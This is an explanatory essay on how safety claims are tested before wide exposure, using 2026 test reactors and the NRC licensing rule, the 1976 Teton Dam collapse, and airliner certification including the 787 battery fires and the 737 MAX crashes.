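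Four test reactors went critical by 4 July 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was first, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250 in Utah on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity in Idaho on 30 June, and Aalo Atomics' test reactor at 20 minutes past midnight on 4 July. According to the trade magazine POWER (2026), Unity came through a successor scheme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, so the pilot programme itself supplied three of the four.

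Ward 250 had to pass the clearest series of checks. It is a small reactor cooled by helium and fuelled by uranium particles sealed in ceramic. Its initial test power is 100 kilowatts of heat, about one 34,000th of Vogtle 3's full thermal power. According to another report by POWER (2026), DOE approved Valar's preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and the final version on 23 April. An operational readiness review of the finished plant, its procedures and its staff came next. Valar then took the reactor critical at essentially zero power, completed its tests at that level and began to raise the power.

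Valar had already done some of the testing separately, which left less to test for the first time in Ward 250. It ran a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel for five months to test heat and pressure. In November 2025, it assembled a separate core at Los Alamos National Laboratory and brought it critical in ten arrangements, using the measurements to check its computer models.

The approvals still came close together. Military aircraft carried the reactor to Utah in February, the same month DOE approved the preliminary analysis. Much of the hardware must therefore have existed before the first of these approvals. Valar's chief executive said in June that the site had been empty nine months earlier. A company building a reactor this small can afford to build before it has permission and risk having to start again, which the owners of Vogtle could not have done.

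A bigger difference from Vogtle was the regulator's position. DOE had a target number of reactors to reach by a set date, and it also had to decide whether each one was safe to start. At Aalo, the Energy Secretary signed the final approval to load fuel, and two days after the reactor went critical he celebrated the fourth success in a statement by the Department of Energy (2026). The AEC had combined promotion and licensing in much the same way when it approved Fermi 1. The judgment of DOE's reviewers is therefore weaker independent evidence than that of reviewers with no deadline. This doesn't show that DOE's reviewers overlooked anything, and the exposure was tiny compared with a power station's.

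### What zero power can show

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen at any power from a fraction of a watt to thousands of megawatts. Physicists describe the reaction with k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. In a critical reactor, k equals 1. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away unless an outside source supplies neutrons.

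To get there safely, the crew adds fuel in small amounts beside a weak neutron source. In a simple model, each neutron from the source leads to this many neutrons altogether:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. As the crew adds fuel, they plot the inverse of the neutron count, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. They can extend the line to estimate how much fuel will make the reactor critical, and stop if the estimate disagrees with the computer model. Aalo followed this general procedure, comparing detector readings with predictions as it loaded each batch of assemblies.

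A successful run is good evidence that the designers have the neutron physics about right. Once the reactor is critical, the crew can measure how much each control rod slows the reaction and by what margin the rods can keep the reactor shut down. Aalo also planned to alter the fuel or the material around it, to test abnormal arrangements that nobody would want to try first at high power.

Zero-power tests reveal very little about heat, the source of most reactor hazards. The fuel stays cool, so the crew learns little about how it expands or bends when hot, and a blocked coolant channel does no damage. Fermi 1 ran at very low power for more than two years before a blockage melted some of its fuel.

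A reactor also keeps producing heat after shutdown, because the radioactive products of fission go on decaying. A reactor that has run for a long time still produces about 6 or 7 percent of its former power just after the reaction stops. For Vogtle 3 that is more than 200 megawatts, which the cooling system has to carry away. For Ward 250 at its initial test power it would be about as much as two or three electric kettles, and after a zero-power run it is close to nothing. That makes zero power a sensible place to start, but it also means a zero-power run can't show that the emergency cooling works.

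Valar made the same distinction in POWER's report: "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering." It also stressed that Ward 250 went critical with its cooling, instruments and controls already in place, unlike a bare core on a laboratory bench. That made the move to power operations easier, but those systems still had to work under real heat.

Aalo planned separate tests for its fuel and its coolant. Its reactor tested the fuel at full scale without power, while a separate prototype, due to start in autumn 2026, was to pump 60,000 pounds of hot sodium without any nuclear fuel. Only a later plant, Aalo-X, would pump sodium through a working core and generate electricity. Aalo wants to run that plant at full power for 100 hours straight and subject it to pump failures and rapid changes in load. The Department of Energy, however, used the name "Aalo-X" for the reactor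 that went critical in July and counted it among "successful advanced reactor designs". The full-power plant that POWER calls Aalo-X did not yet exist.

### Using test-reactor evidence in a commercial licence

These results matter beyond the test sites because a rule that the NRC finalised in the autumn of 2026 lets a company applying for a commercial licence cite an earlier authorisation by DOE or the Pentagon as evidence that its design is safe. The rule therefore extends to military projects as well as DOE's. In August 2026 the Army awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion for small reactors at military bases, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.

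The NRC already required applicants with new kinds of reactor to show that each safety feature works. They could do this through a combination of analysis, component tests and experience, or by building a prototype and testing it over a sufficient range of normal conditions, disturbances and specified accidents. A zero-power run alone falls far short of the prototype option. Under the new rule, an applicant may use the earlier authorisation to help meet the requirement. The final text requires the applicant to identify how the earlier work satisfies NRC regulations and to address any change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the safety analysis.

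The objections came in about 136 sets of comments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Oregon Department of Energy and New York's state energy research authority among the critics. Opponents argued that companies could avoid independent civilian oversight, especially if the military classified some of the data. They also pointed out that DOE and the Pentagon may accept different levels of risk and different arrangements for containing an accident. Supporters, including Valar and the Heritage Foundation, complained that the usual route was slow and expensive.

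The NRC replied that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to forego an independent review" and added a passage confirming that applicants must meet the same requirements as before. This is a good answer to the claim that the rule itself lowers the standard.

It is less convincing about how thorough the NRC's review will be. The executive order behind the rule directed the agency to focus on new risks and not revisit those that DOE or the Pentagon had already addressed. When the NRC (2026) proposed the rule in April, it expected that it "would not need to repeat technical reviews" of the same scope. An independent review can mean redoing an analysis or only checking that it applies to the new plant, and such a check will miss an error in the original analysis. The agency also has fewer people for either kind of review. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost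 its "most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts.

Guidance signed in December 2025 lets NRC staff observe DOE and Pentagon reviews, ask questions and offer comments, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. An NRC engineer who has followed a test reactor from the start should be better at spotting where a commercial version differs, but may also find it harder to object later to something they let pass the first time.

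The final rule was to take effect 30 days after its publication in the Federal Register. NRC guidance on how to apply took effect on 23 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the agency was publishing the rule separately and had narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards earlier that month. The AEC had overridden this committee's doubts about Fermi 1 in 1956. Outside review of test-reactor evidence would be particularly useful at this point.

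### What counts as construction

The effect of requiring approval before construction depends on which work counts as construction. Under Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules that took effect in April 2026, a developer can ask for a limited work authorisation before it has a full permit. *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* (eCFR, 2026) says this can cover driving piles, pouring concrete in an excavation and laying the foundations of parts that would otherwise need a permit. The developer must submit a safety analysis for the work it wants to start and a plan for restoring the site if the NRC later refuses the permit. The plan offers modest protection against the momentum of work already begun, because the developer has to consider the cost of a refusal before spending the money.

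On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page licensing revision with 17 measures, including a change to the definition of construction. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he was aiming for the commissioners to review a final version "around the end of this year or perhaps early next year", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*.

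The proposal would also loosen the combined licence in response to the experience at Vogtle. A certified design has a top tier of details that a builder cannot change without the NRC's approval. The NRC now thinks that it and the industry put too much into that tier, so Vogtle's builders had to request changes that "may not have been important to safety". Under the proposal, builders could make some of these changes without a special exemption if they met set criteria. The NRC would also find it harder to order changes to a certified design once construction had begun. That would spare builders some expensive rework, but construction is also when people start to find out whether the design can be built as drawn.

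## Teton Dam: the first filling as the test

An embankment dam is a bank of compacted earth or rock across a river valley. Engineers can test the soil in a laboratory and drill into the rock underneath, but the dam doesn't carry its real load until the reservoir fills. Reactor operators can pause at a power plateau, but dam operators can hold the water at one level only if they can release it as fast as the river brings it in. In the spring of 1976 the US Bureau of Reclamation filled the reservoir behind its new Teton Dam in Idaho without being able to release water that fast, and on 5 June the dam collapsed.

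### What the water tests

Water pressure increases in proportion to depth, so the total push on a dam increases with the square of the depth:

push on each metre of the dam's length = ½ × weight of a cubic metre of water × depth²

A reservoir at half its final depth exerts only a quarter of its final force on the dam. The last quarter of the depth adds nearly half of the final force. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Teton Dam History*, the water at Teton was 270 feet deep when the dam failed, so the water pressure at the bottom was about eight atmospheres.

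An embankment is usually heavy enough to withstand the water's push, but every earth dam leaks a little. Builders put a core of fine soil in the middle to slow the seepage, and they usually protect it with filters, layers of coarser material that let water through but hold the soil back. If water escapes through an unprotected path, it can carry soil with it. The channel then widens, more water flows through, and the soil washes away faster. Engineers call this internal erosion, or piping when it forms a tunnel. Until the reservoir fills, there is little water pressure to reveal a crack in the core or the rock beside it.

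Foster, Fell and Spannagle (2000), in *The statistics of embankment dam failures and accidents*, compared failed and nearly failed dams with the world's dams as a whole. Citing their work, Robbins and Griffiths (2018) attribute 46 percent of historical embankment failures to internal erosion. A Bureau of Reclamation study quoted in Dam Toolbox's *First Filling and Monitoring* found that about two-thirds of all dam failures happen during the first filling or the first five years of operation. That figure includes failures after the first filling, but it still means that most failures happen in a small part of a dam's expected life.

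### A design judged by its own designers

After the collapse, the Secretary of the Interior and the governor of Idaho appointed an independent panel of nine specialists. *Report to U.S. Department of the Interior and State of Idaho* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976) describes a difficult site. The canyon walls were volcanic rock full of open cracks that water could move through in almost any direction.

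The Bureau planned to seal the rock with grout, a liquid cement mixture pumped into boreholes. Trials showed that the upper 70 feet were too open for this, so the designers had a trench cut through that layer and filled with windblown silt, the same material as the dam's core. Below the trench, they relied on a curtain of grout. The silt eroded very easily and lay directly against the cracked rock.

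The trench was also steep and narrow. Soil in such a trench can wedge itself between the walls, an effect called arching, so that the weight above no longer presses fully on the soil at the bottom. Water can then split the soil open when:

water pressure > sideways stress in the soil + tensile strength of the soil

Arching reduces the stress on the right of this inequality, while a rising reservoir increases the pressure on the left. Chadwick and colleagues calculated that the water pressure could have exceeded this threshold near where the dam failed.

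Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined how the Bureau had reached these decisions. They reported in *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977) that the designers had considered putting a filter in the trench, but left it out because they expected too little water to flow there to erode the silt. A safer design was available at the time. The Army Corps of Engineers, the other large federal dam builder, had used similar silt at Ririe Dam, also in eastern Idaho, but had surrounded the core with filters, the first about 10,000 times more permeable than the silt.

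The principal designer told GAO he had intended every open crack under the silt to be sealed, but the instructions were so unclear that the site staff left most of the cracks in the trench walls open. Designers visited three times after construction began, but not while workers were filling the cracks.

No outside engineers reviewed the design. The Bureau built the dam and judged its own safety claim. Its designers were so confident that they left out the instruments that could have detected seepage inside the dam. The filling was supposed to test whether the design controlled seepage, but the Bureau had already assumed that it would when it left out the instruments.

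### A limit the Bureau could not keep

The Bureau's instructions of October 1971 let the reservoir rise at any speed until the water was about 165 feet deep. Above that, it could rise no more than one foot a day, so that engineers could watch the dam and act if something went wrong.

They needed two outlets to keep to this limit. The auxiliary outlet could release 850 cubic feet of water a second, and according to the instructions, the river's flow would exceed this after 1 May. The main outlet, which could release about 3,400, had to be ready by then.

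The Bureau could have waited until the main outlet was finished before storing water. According to GAO, it decided to begin in October 1975 because one contractor was due to test the power station's turbines the following May and needed the reservoir to be high enough by then. The Bureau apparently wanted to avoid a claim for delay. On 3 October it closed the main outlet so that another contractor could finish it, and the reservoir began to fill almost eight weeks before the embankment reached its full height.

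On 3 March 1976 Robert Robison, the Bureau's chief engineer at the site, asked the design office in Denver to relax the limit. A faster filling would let the Bureau test the turbines at high pressure, generate full power that year and open the lake for recreation in 1977. It would also show how well the grout curtain worked. Robison added that heavy spring flows might make the limit impossible to keep anyway.

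The Bureau's Denver office raised the filling limit to two feet a day. It relied on 19 observation wells around the dam and reservoir, which it called superior to the usual monitoring. Chadwick and colleagues thought the wells had minimal value for judging the dam's safety because they had not been placed for that purpose. A senior designer later told GAO that his colleagues had little choice but to allow the faster rate, since the snowmelt was going to exceed what the auxiliary outlet could release.

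The reservoir rose faster than even the new limit allowed. In mid-April it rose by up to 3.1 feet in a day while the auxiliary outlet was running at about a third of its capacity. From 11 May until the failure it rose an average of 3.0 feet a day, with a maximum of 4.3 feet on 18 May. By then the auxiliary outlet was fully open. The spring flow was within the range the designers had allowed for, and snow surveys had forecast it fairly accurately.

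The main outlet was nearly finished. On 14 May Robison reported that the painters would need until at least 10 June, and that their employer would make a claim if the outlet was opened sooner. Denver replied in a letter dated 4 June that the outlet could stay closed until the painting was done unless the filling caused problems, but the letter was still in the post when the dam failed.

### The morning of 5 June

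On 3 June staff found small springs of clear water in the canyon wall, well downstream of the dam. Robison took the clear water as a good sign, since muddy water would have meant soil was washing out. Inspectors looked again on the evening of 4 June and saw nothing wrong with the dam itself, and nobody kept watch overnight.

At about seven the next morning, workers arriving at the site saw water where the dam met the right-hand wall of the canyon. By half past eight a muddy stream of 20 to 30 cubic feet a second was running near the base. Robison arrived at about nine. He thought his staff could control the leak and decided not to warn people downstream because he didn't want to cause a panic.

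At about half past ten there was a loud burst, and water began pouring from a tunnel about six feet wide in the face of the dam. Robison called the sheriffs of two counties. Bulldozer drivers pushed rock into the hole until they lost two of their machines in it. Other drivers tried to fill a whirlpool that had opened in the reservoir. Someone went to prepare the main outlet, but that would take six to eight hours. Just before noon the top of the dam fell in.

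Chadwick and colleagues attribute 14 deaths directly or indirectly to the failure, while GAO counts 11. At the time, the best estimate of the damage was about $400 million. The water wrecked much of Sugar City and Rexburg, whose residents had taken no part in the decision to fill the reservoir quickly. The project's emergency plan covered fires, bombings, enemy attack and earthquakes, but had no procedure for evacuating people if the dam failed. One sheriff didn't realise from Robison's call that the danger was immediate, and the radio station he contacted let a taped programme continue before broadcasting the warning. Officials agreed that many more people would have died if the dam had failed at night.

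### Would slower filling have saved it?

The Bureau had made a wrong claim about the design and had run the test without the means to stop it. Chadwick and colleagues blamed the design, though they couldn't tell whether the first leak went through unsealed rock under the trench or through cracks in the silt, because the flood had carried the evidence away. Either way, they wrote, the designers had expected too much of the grout curtain and should have made the inevitable leakage harmless. They thought slower filling would have delayed the failure, but that "a similar failure would have occurred at some later date".

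The mechanics support this, because whether the water can crack the silt depends mainly on the reservoir's height, and a slow filling eventually reaches the same height. If the Bureau had kept to one foot a day from 22 April, when the limit first applied, the water would have been about 58 feet lower on 5 June. Around the beginning of August, it would have reached the level at which the dam failed.

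The panel's chapter on the filling is less definite than its summary. There, the panel says that slower filling, with instruments in the right places, might have warned engineers early enough to lower the water and investigate. It was equally possible, the panel says, that the dam would only have failed later. GAO concluded that nobody knows. The difference matters because slow filling is meant to give engineers time to find and repair a fault, and in August the Bureau would probably have had a working main outlet.

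An open outlet would not have saved the dam on the morning of the collapse. The two outlets together could release about 4,250 cubic feet a second from a full reservoir with a surface of 2,100 acres. In the five hours between the first sighting of the leak and the collapse, they would have lowered the water by less than a foot, even with no river flowing in, and the leak was about 100 feet below the surface.

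The Bureau told GAO that with the main outlet it could have lowered the reservoir by a foot a day during the three weeks before the failure. Starting in mid-May, that would have left the water on 5 June more than 80 feet lower than it actually was. There was some reason to act, because between 13 May and 1 June the water in wells on the right side of the dam rose by 70 to 151 feet, more than the reservoir did. The site staff had no criteria for judging these readings and sent them to Denver by the usual routine, so they arrived the day after the collapse. Designers there said that seeing the readings earlier could have led them to open the main outlet.

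Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design and construction, defended the decision to relax the limit. He told Congress that the Bureau had done the same in 36 other fillings without causing a problem, and that eight reservoirs had risen faster than Teton's maximum. This is weak evidence about Teton, because a well-designed dam on sound rock may tolerate fast filling. The record mostly shows that the Bureau had seldom needed the precaution.

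The Bureau had needed a large outlet to save Fontenelle Dam in Wyoming in 1965. That dam also stood on cracked rock, and its reservoir also rose too fast after heavy snow while the main outlet was out of use for repairs. A leak washed away more than 10,000 cubic yards of the embankment. Operators lowered the water in time because the leak grew more slowly than Teton's and the main outlet was five times as large. The Bureau had built such a large outlet to save money on the spillway, the overflow channel for floods. Two years after the leak, its chief engineer wrote that reservoirs on poor foundations needed "slow, controlled filling".

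### What US guidance asks for now

GAO recommended that the Bureau finish the outlets and install all instruments before filling began, keep watch day and night at critical stages, and tell site staff what range of readings to expect. It wanted independent engineers to review the monitoring as well as the design. The Bureau had already announced that outside consultants would review the designs of all its future major dams.

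Later guidance contains much of this. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' 1996 dam-safety pamphlet, *EP 1110-2-13*, describes the initial filling as the first test of whether the dam performs its function. The Corps asks for a written plan that specifies the preferred filling rate and the options for controlling it, the surveillance needed to detect the most likely problems, and arrangements for reading instruments and inspecting the dam. Its 2014 dam-safety regulation, *ER 1110-2-1156*, has a chapter on such plans and their approval. An older Corps document, the *Initial Reservoir Filling Plan* for Lost Creek Lake in Oregon, set out the resident engineer's responsibilities and distinguished routine conditions from alert conditions.

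A filling plan can include hold points at chosen water levels, set an alarm value for each instrument, and name the person who may stop the filling without asking anyone else. At Teton, the people with the readings didn't know which ones should worry them, and those who might have recognized a problem were in Denver and received the readings by mail.

Dam Toolbox recommends that operators justify any departure from the plan in writing and get the designers' approval. This is sensible, but the Bureau did both at Teton in March 1976. *Description & Background*, a lesson from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, sets a stricter rule, advising owners to schedule the first filling after completing the dam, its spillways and outlets, and the instruments. Under that rule the Bureau could not have started in October 1975, whatever its reasons. It would have had to make sure it could stop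 the test before starting it, when waiting meant a contractor's claim and a later opening. By May the river was bringing in more water than the one working outlet could release, so the Bureau could no longer stop the reservoir from rising.

Operators' ability to stop a filling is a matter of degree. In 1977 California officials told GAO that their outlets could generally empty at least half a reservoir in 14 days, while Bureau and Corps reservoirs took 90 to 120 days to empty most of the way. Officials at all three agencies thought outlets big enough to lower a very large reservoir quickly would be impractical. Releasing water also has risks. Holding Teton's rise to one foot a day in mid-May would at times have sent up to 30 percent more water down the river than its channel could safely carry.

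At a dam built to control floods, the first filling may take years. Operators keep the reservoir low to leave room for floodwater, so the water reaches a new height only in an exceptional flood. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers treats each new height as part of the initial filling. The next part of the test therefore happens during a flood, when operators have the least control over how fast the water rises.

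## Airliners: built early, barred from passengers until certified

An American aircraft maker needs no permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to build airliners, and it can finish many of them before the FAA approves the design. No airline may carry passengers on them until that approval, so the FAA's main check comes after construction. The number of people exposed to any fault then grows quickly, and within a few years a successful type may carry many thousands of passengers a day. If something goes wrong at that stage, the FAA has to decide whether to ground a fleet that airlines already depend on.

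### From application to certificate

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The maker and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force when the maker applies. If the design includes something the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how this worked for the Boeing 787. Boeing applied for a certificate in March 2003 and told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries. The FAA decided that its battery rules were inadequate because lithium-ion cells were more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose the heat. It drew up nine special conditions, which took effect in November 2007, including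 one that required a design that ruled out thermal runaway.

The maker also writes a certification plan, which sets out the tests and analyses it will use to show that the design meets each rule. The plan works much like a preliminary safety case, because the FAA agrees beforehand on what will count as evidence. The FAA first approved the plan for the 787's electrical system in December 2005, almost two years before the special conditions were final, and Boeing had to keep the plan up to date.

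Test aircraft fly under an experimental certificate, which does not allow paying passengers. The maker's pilots fly first and gradually extend the range of speeds, altitudes and weights. When the maker can show that the aircraft is ready and matches its drawings, the FAA issues a type inspection authorization. From then on, FAA pilots or people acting for the FAA join the test flights that count towards certification. Near the end, the aircraft has to fly at least 150 hours to show that its systems work reliably, or 300 if it has a new type of turbine engine. After the design receives its type certificate, the maker still needs approval to produce it, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

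Boeing's own employees do much of the judging. The FAA lets approved Boeing engineers make certain findings on its behalf, although only the FAA can issue the certificate. This saves the agency from employing an expert in every part of an airliner, but it means some of the people who accept a safety claim work for the company making that claim.

The 737 MAX 10 completed this process on 20 October 2026. According to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX-10 Deliveries*, its test programme included more than 2,000 hours in the air and 1,000 on the ground. A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must have a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. No flight test programme could show this directly, since 2,000 hours is one 500,000th of a billion. Test flights show much about how the aircraft handles and whether its systems work together, but the evidence that disastrous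 failures are rare enough comes mostly from analysis.

### Finished aircraft with nowhere to go

Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that Boeing had already built a handful of MAX 10s when the regulator certified the model. Boeing has taken a larger risk on the 777X, a family of long-range, twin-engine airliners. The first model, the 777-9, was due in service in 2020 but first flew only in January of that year.

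Building before certification lets a company keep its factory working and deliver quickly once the certificate arrives, but tests may show that the design has to change. In August 2024 Boeing found that a part carrying an engine's thrust to the airframe had failed on a 777-9 test aircraft, and it suspended test flights until January 2025. Aircraft it has already built for customers also need modifications. Emirates, the largest customer, said in 2026 that it would refuse its first ten, according to Aviation Week's *Emirates Plans To Reject Early-Build Boeing 777-9s*. Singapore Airlines said in November that it did not plan to reject any, according to CAPA's *Singapore Airlines confirms 777-9 delivery schedule remains unchanged* (2026).

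AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026) reports that Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge on the programme in the third quarter of 2025. Justice Brennan's answer in the Fermi 1 case, that the builder carries the financial risk, holds fairly well here. The FAA has not rushed to rescue the investment, and Boeing can modify an unsold aircraft, whereas the owners of Shoreham could not move their reactor away from Long Island. But airlines bear some of the cost. Lufthansa, for example, has to keep flying old four-engine Airbus A340s while it waits.

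By mid-November 2026 the 777-9 still had no certificate. In its third-quarter results, Boeing (2026) said certification flights were continuing and it still expected the first delivery in 2027. The same day, its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the FAA had not yet authorised Boeing to complete those flights, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026).

The main obstacle was a seal in the GE9X engine that wore badly. In September, GE's finance chief was confident that the seal would not delay entry into service in 2027 (KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*). But by November, Boeing had told Lufthansa to expect its first aircraft in the second quarter of 2027 instead of the first quarter, and would not guarantee that date. The Russian report *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) says that Boeing could not finish its remaining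 tests for long over-water flights until the FAA approved a change to the seal.

### Earning the right to cross an ocean

Those tests replace experience that airlines used to gain in service. If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine, it has to reach an airport on the other. A US rule from 1953 generally kept these aircraft within an hour of an airport at single-engine speed, so they could not take the most direct routes across oceans. The FAA began to allow two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, under rules now known as ETOPS. An airline usually needed a year's experience with the same combination of airframe and engine before it could fly up to two hours from an airport, and another year at that limit before it could fly up to three. The engines also had to prove reliable across the whole fleet.

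For three hours, the FAA's target was about one engine shutdown in flight for every 50,000 hours an engine ran. If engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is roughly:

chance per flight hour = (2 ÷ 50,000) × (3 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 2.4 in a billion

The first bracket is the chance that either engine stops in a given hour. The second is the chance that the remaining engine stops during a three-hour flight to safety. The result is small because the formula multiplies two small numbers, which is valid only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. The ETOPS rules therefore also cover maintenance. For example, airlines try to avoid having the same person do the same job on both engines before a flight.

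Passenger service was a form of staged release. Passengers were on board from the beginning, but at first they were never more than an hour from a runway. By the time an airline flew three hours from one, engineers had seen how the engines aged and what mistakes its mechanics made.

Boeing wanted the original 777 to be allowed to fly up to three hours from an airport from its first day in service, because airlines were buying it to cross oceans. The FAA agreed to special conditions under which tests and design work could replace experience in airline service. The engine maker ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground with its rotating parts out of balance, so that it would shake and wear faster. The auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that can supply electricity if a main generator fails, had its own 3,000-cycle test. Boeing flew a 777 through 1,000 flights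 under airline-like conditions and made eight three-hour flights on one engine. It also had to show how the design avoided faults that had stopped engines on earlier aircraft, and track every problem in testing until it had found and fixed the cause.

The FAA gave its approval on 30 May 1995, and United Airlines carried the first paying passengers on 7 June.

These tests could not measure the shutdown rate. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted three hours, the two engines would have run for a total of only 6,000 hours, and the target was one shutdown per 50,000 hours. The argument was instead that most shutdowns have causes engineers know about, that the test conditions would reveal those causes early, and that Boeing would correct whatever appeared. This argument is reasonable when the new engine resembles older ones with a long record, but weaker for a new technology, because engineers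 have no list of past failures to design against.

Early approval spared airlines a year or more of flying routes they hadn't bought the aircraft for. The benefit to passengers is less clear. They no longer fly on the aircraft during a trial period within an hour of an airport, but a fault that the tests miss may first appear three hours from one. The approval has also become hard to postpone. In principle an airline could start with routes close to airports, as airlines did in the 1980s, but none ordered the 777-9 for those routes. In June 2026 Boeing did not know when the 777-9's ETOPS tests would take place but maintained that they would not affect deliveries, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification faced another delay.

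### One failure in ten million hours

By January 2013 the 787 also had permission to fly up to three hours from an airport. That month, batteries of the same model failed on two 787s within nine days. On 7 January, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. A mechanic then found the battery for the auxiliary power unit on fire. On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 carrying passengers over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing.

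Boeing had estimated that a cell in one of these batteries would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures by then would have been 0.0052. For rare independent events, the chance of two or more is about half the square of the expected number:

0.0052² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000

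It is much more likely that the estimate was wrong. The observed rate was one failure in 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the claimed rate, although two failures are too few to give more than a rough estimate of the true rate.

The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had no service record for the 787's cells, so it used the record of about 14,000 larger industrial cells of a similar design, none of which had failed. A record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how long the cells have run. It applies to another product only if the two work under similar conditions. NTSB investigators found no documented comparison of the two uses. An industrial cell never goes through the changes in altitude that an airliner's battery does on every flight, and such stresses might cause new failures or make known ones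 happen sooner.

Boeing also made an assumption that mattered more for safety: if one cell short-circuited internally, it might smoke, but the heat would not set off the seven cells beside it. Boeing had concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, and designed protections against that. Its evidence about short circuits was a single test in November 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a battery. The cell vented, and the cells beside it grew hotter but did not vent.

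In 2006, GS Yuasa tested an early version of the battery at the compartment's ordinary in-flight temperature, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft. After the two failures, investigators repeated the test under other conditions. At the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C), thermal runaway spread through the battery even without grounding. When Japanese investigators grounded the battery as in the aircraft, thermal runaway spread both at that temperature and at 86°F (30°C). It stayed in one cell only when the battery was both cooler and ungrounded, as in the 2006 test.

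There had been warnings during development. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery caught fire at a supplier's building while staff were charging it for a test, probably after an internal short circuit. In July 2009 a cell went into thermal runaway during a test of the whole electrical system. The heat did not spread that time, but the NTSB argued that nobody should have treated this as confirming the nail test, because the July test was not designed to study spreading.

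The FAA approved the plan without asking for a test in which one cell of the final battery went into thermal runaway. Boeing's representatives and FAA engineers had reviewed the safety assessment several times, but it did not plainly state the assumption about neighbouring cells or trace it to the special condition on uncontrolled heating. This made the reviewers less likely to notice how much of the assessment relied on one test. In the final finding that FlightGlobal quotes, the investigators blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for not identifying that deficiency. The FAA disagreed in part. A joint FAA and Boeing team concluded in 2014 that the 787 "was soundly designed", though both organisations were reviewing their own work.

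Four days after the Boston fire, the FAA announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems but let airlines keep flying it. It grounded the 787 after the second failure, hours after the two Japanese airlines had voluntarily stopped flying it. In April 2013 it approved a redesign. Boeing had put more insulation between cells and made short circuits less likely. It had also enclosed the battery in a steel box with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft, so the safety claim no longer depended on keeping every failure inside one cell. The Teton investigators had called for much the same change of approach when they wrote that the dam's designers should have made leakage harmless. In January 2014 a cell in the redesigned battery vented on a parked 787 in Japan, and this time the damage stayed inside the box.

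### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misread the angle at which the wing met the air, and software called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, assuming that a crew would recognise the problem and use an existing procedure for a runaway tail control.

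On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this situation to the flight manual. Boeing began to rewrite the software, and the MAX stayed in service in the meantime.

FAA staff also estimated that, without a fix, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public in December 2019, and the committee's chairman accused the FAA of gambling with passengers' lives.

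The decision looks less strange given that the FAA expected to wait only a few months. If an aircraft works for about 25 years, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one crash per 8,000 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 aircraft were in service during the four and a half months between the two crashes. On those figures, the chance of a crash in that period was between 1 and 2 percent, even if the new instructions had no effect. This rough calculation shows how officials can feel able to accept a short delay even when the projected total number of crashes is intolerable.

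A one or two percent chance of killing a planeload of people is still large, and passengers were not asked to accept it. The estimate was also fragile because it depended on assumptions about how often the sensor would fail and how often pilots would recover, and the Lion Air crash had just given a reason to doubt the assumption about pilots. Using the same sort of judgment to decide whether the fleet could keep flying produced a precise estimate, but officials also needed to know how high the risk would be if pilots coped much less well than expected.

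On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had still not finished the new software, and MCAS had again acted on a false reading. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail control, as instructed, but at that speed they could not move the control back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

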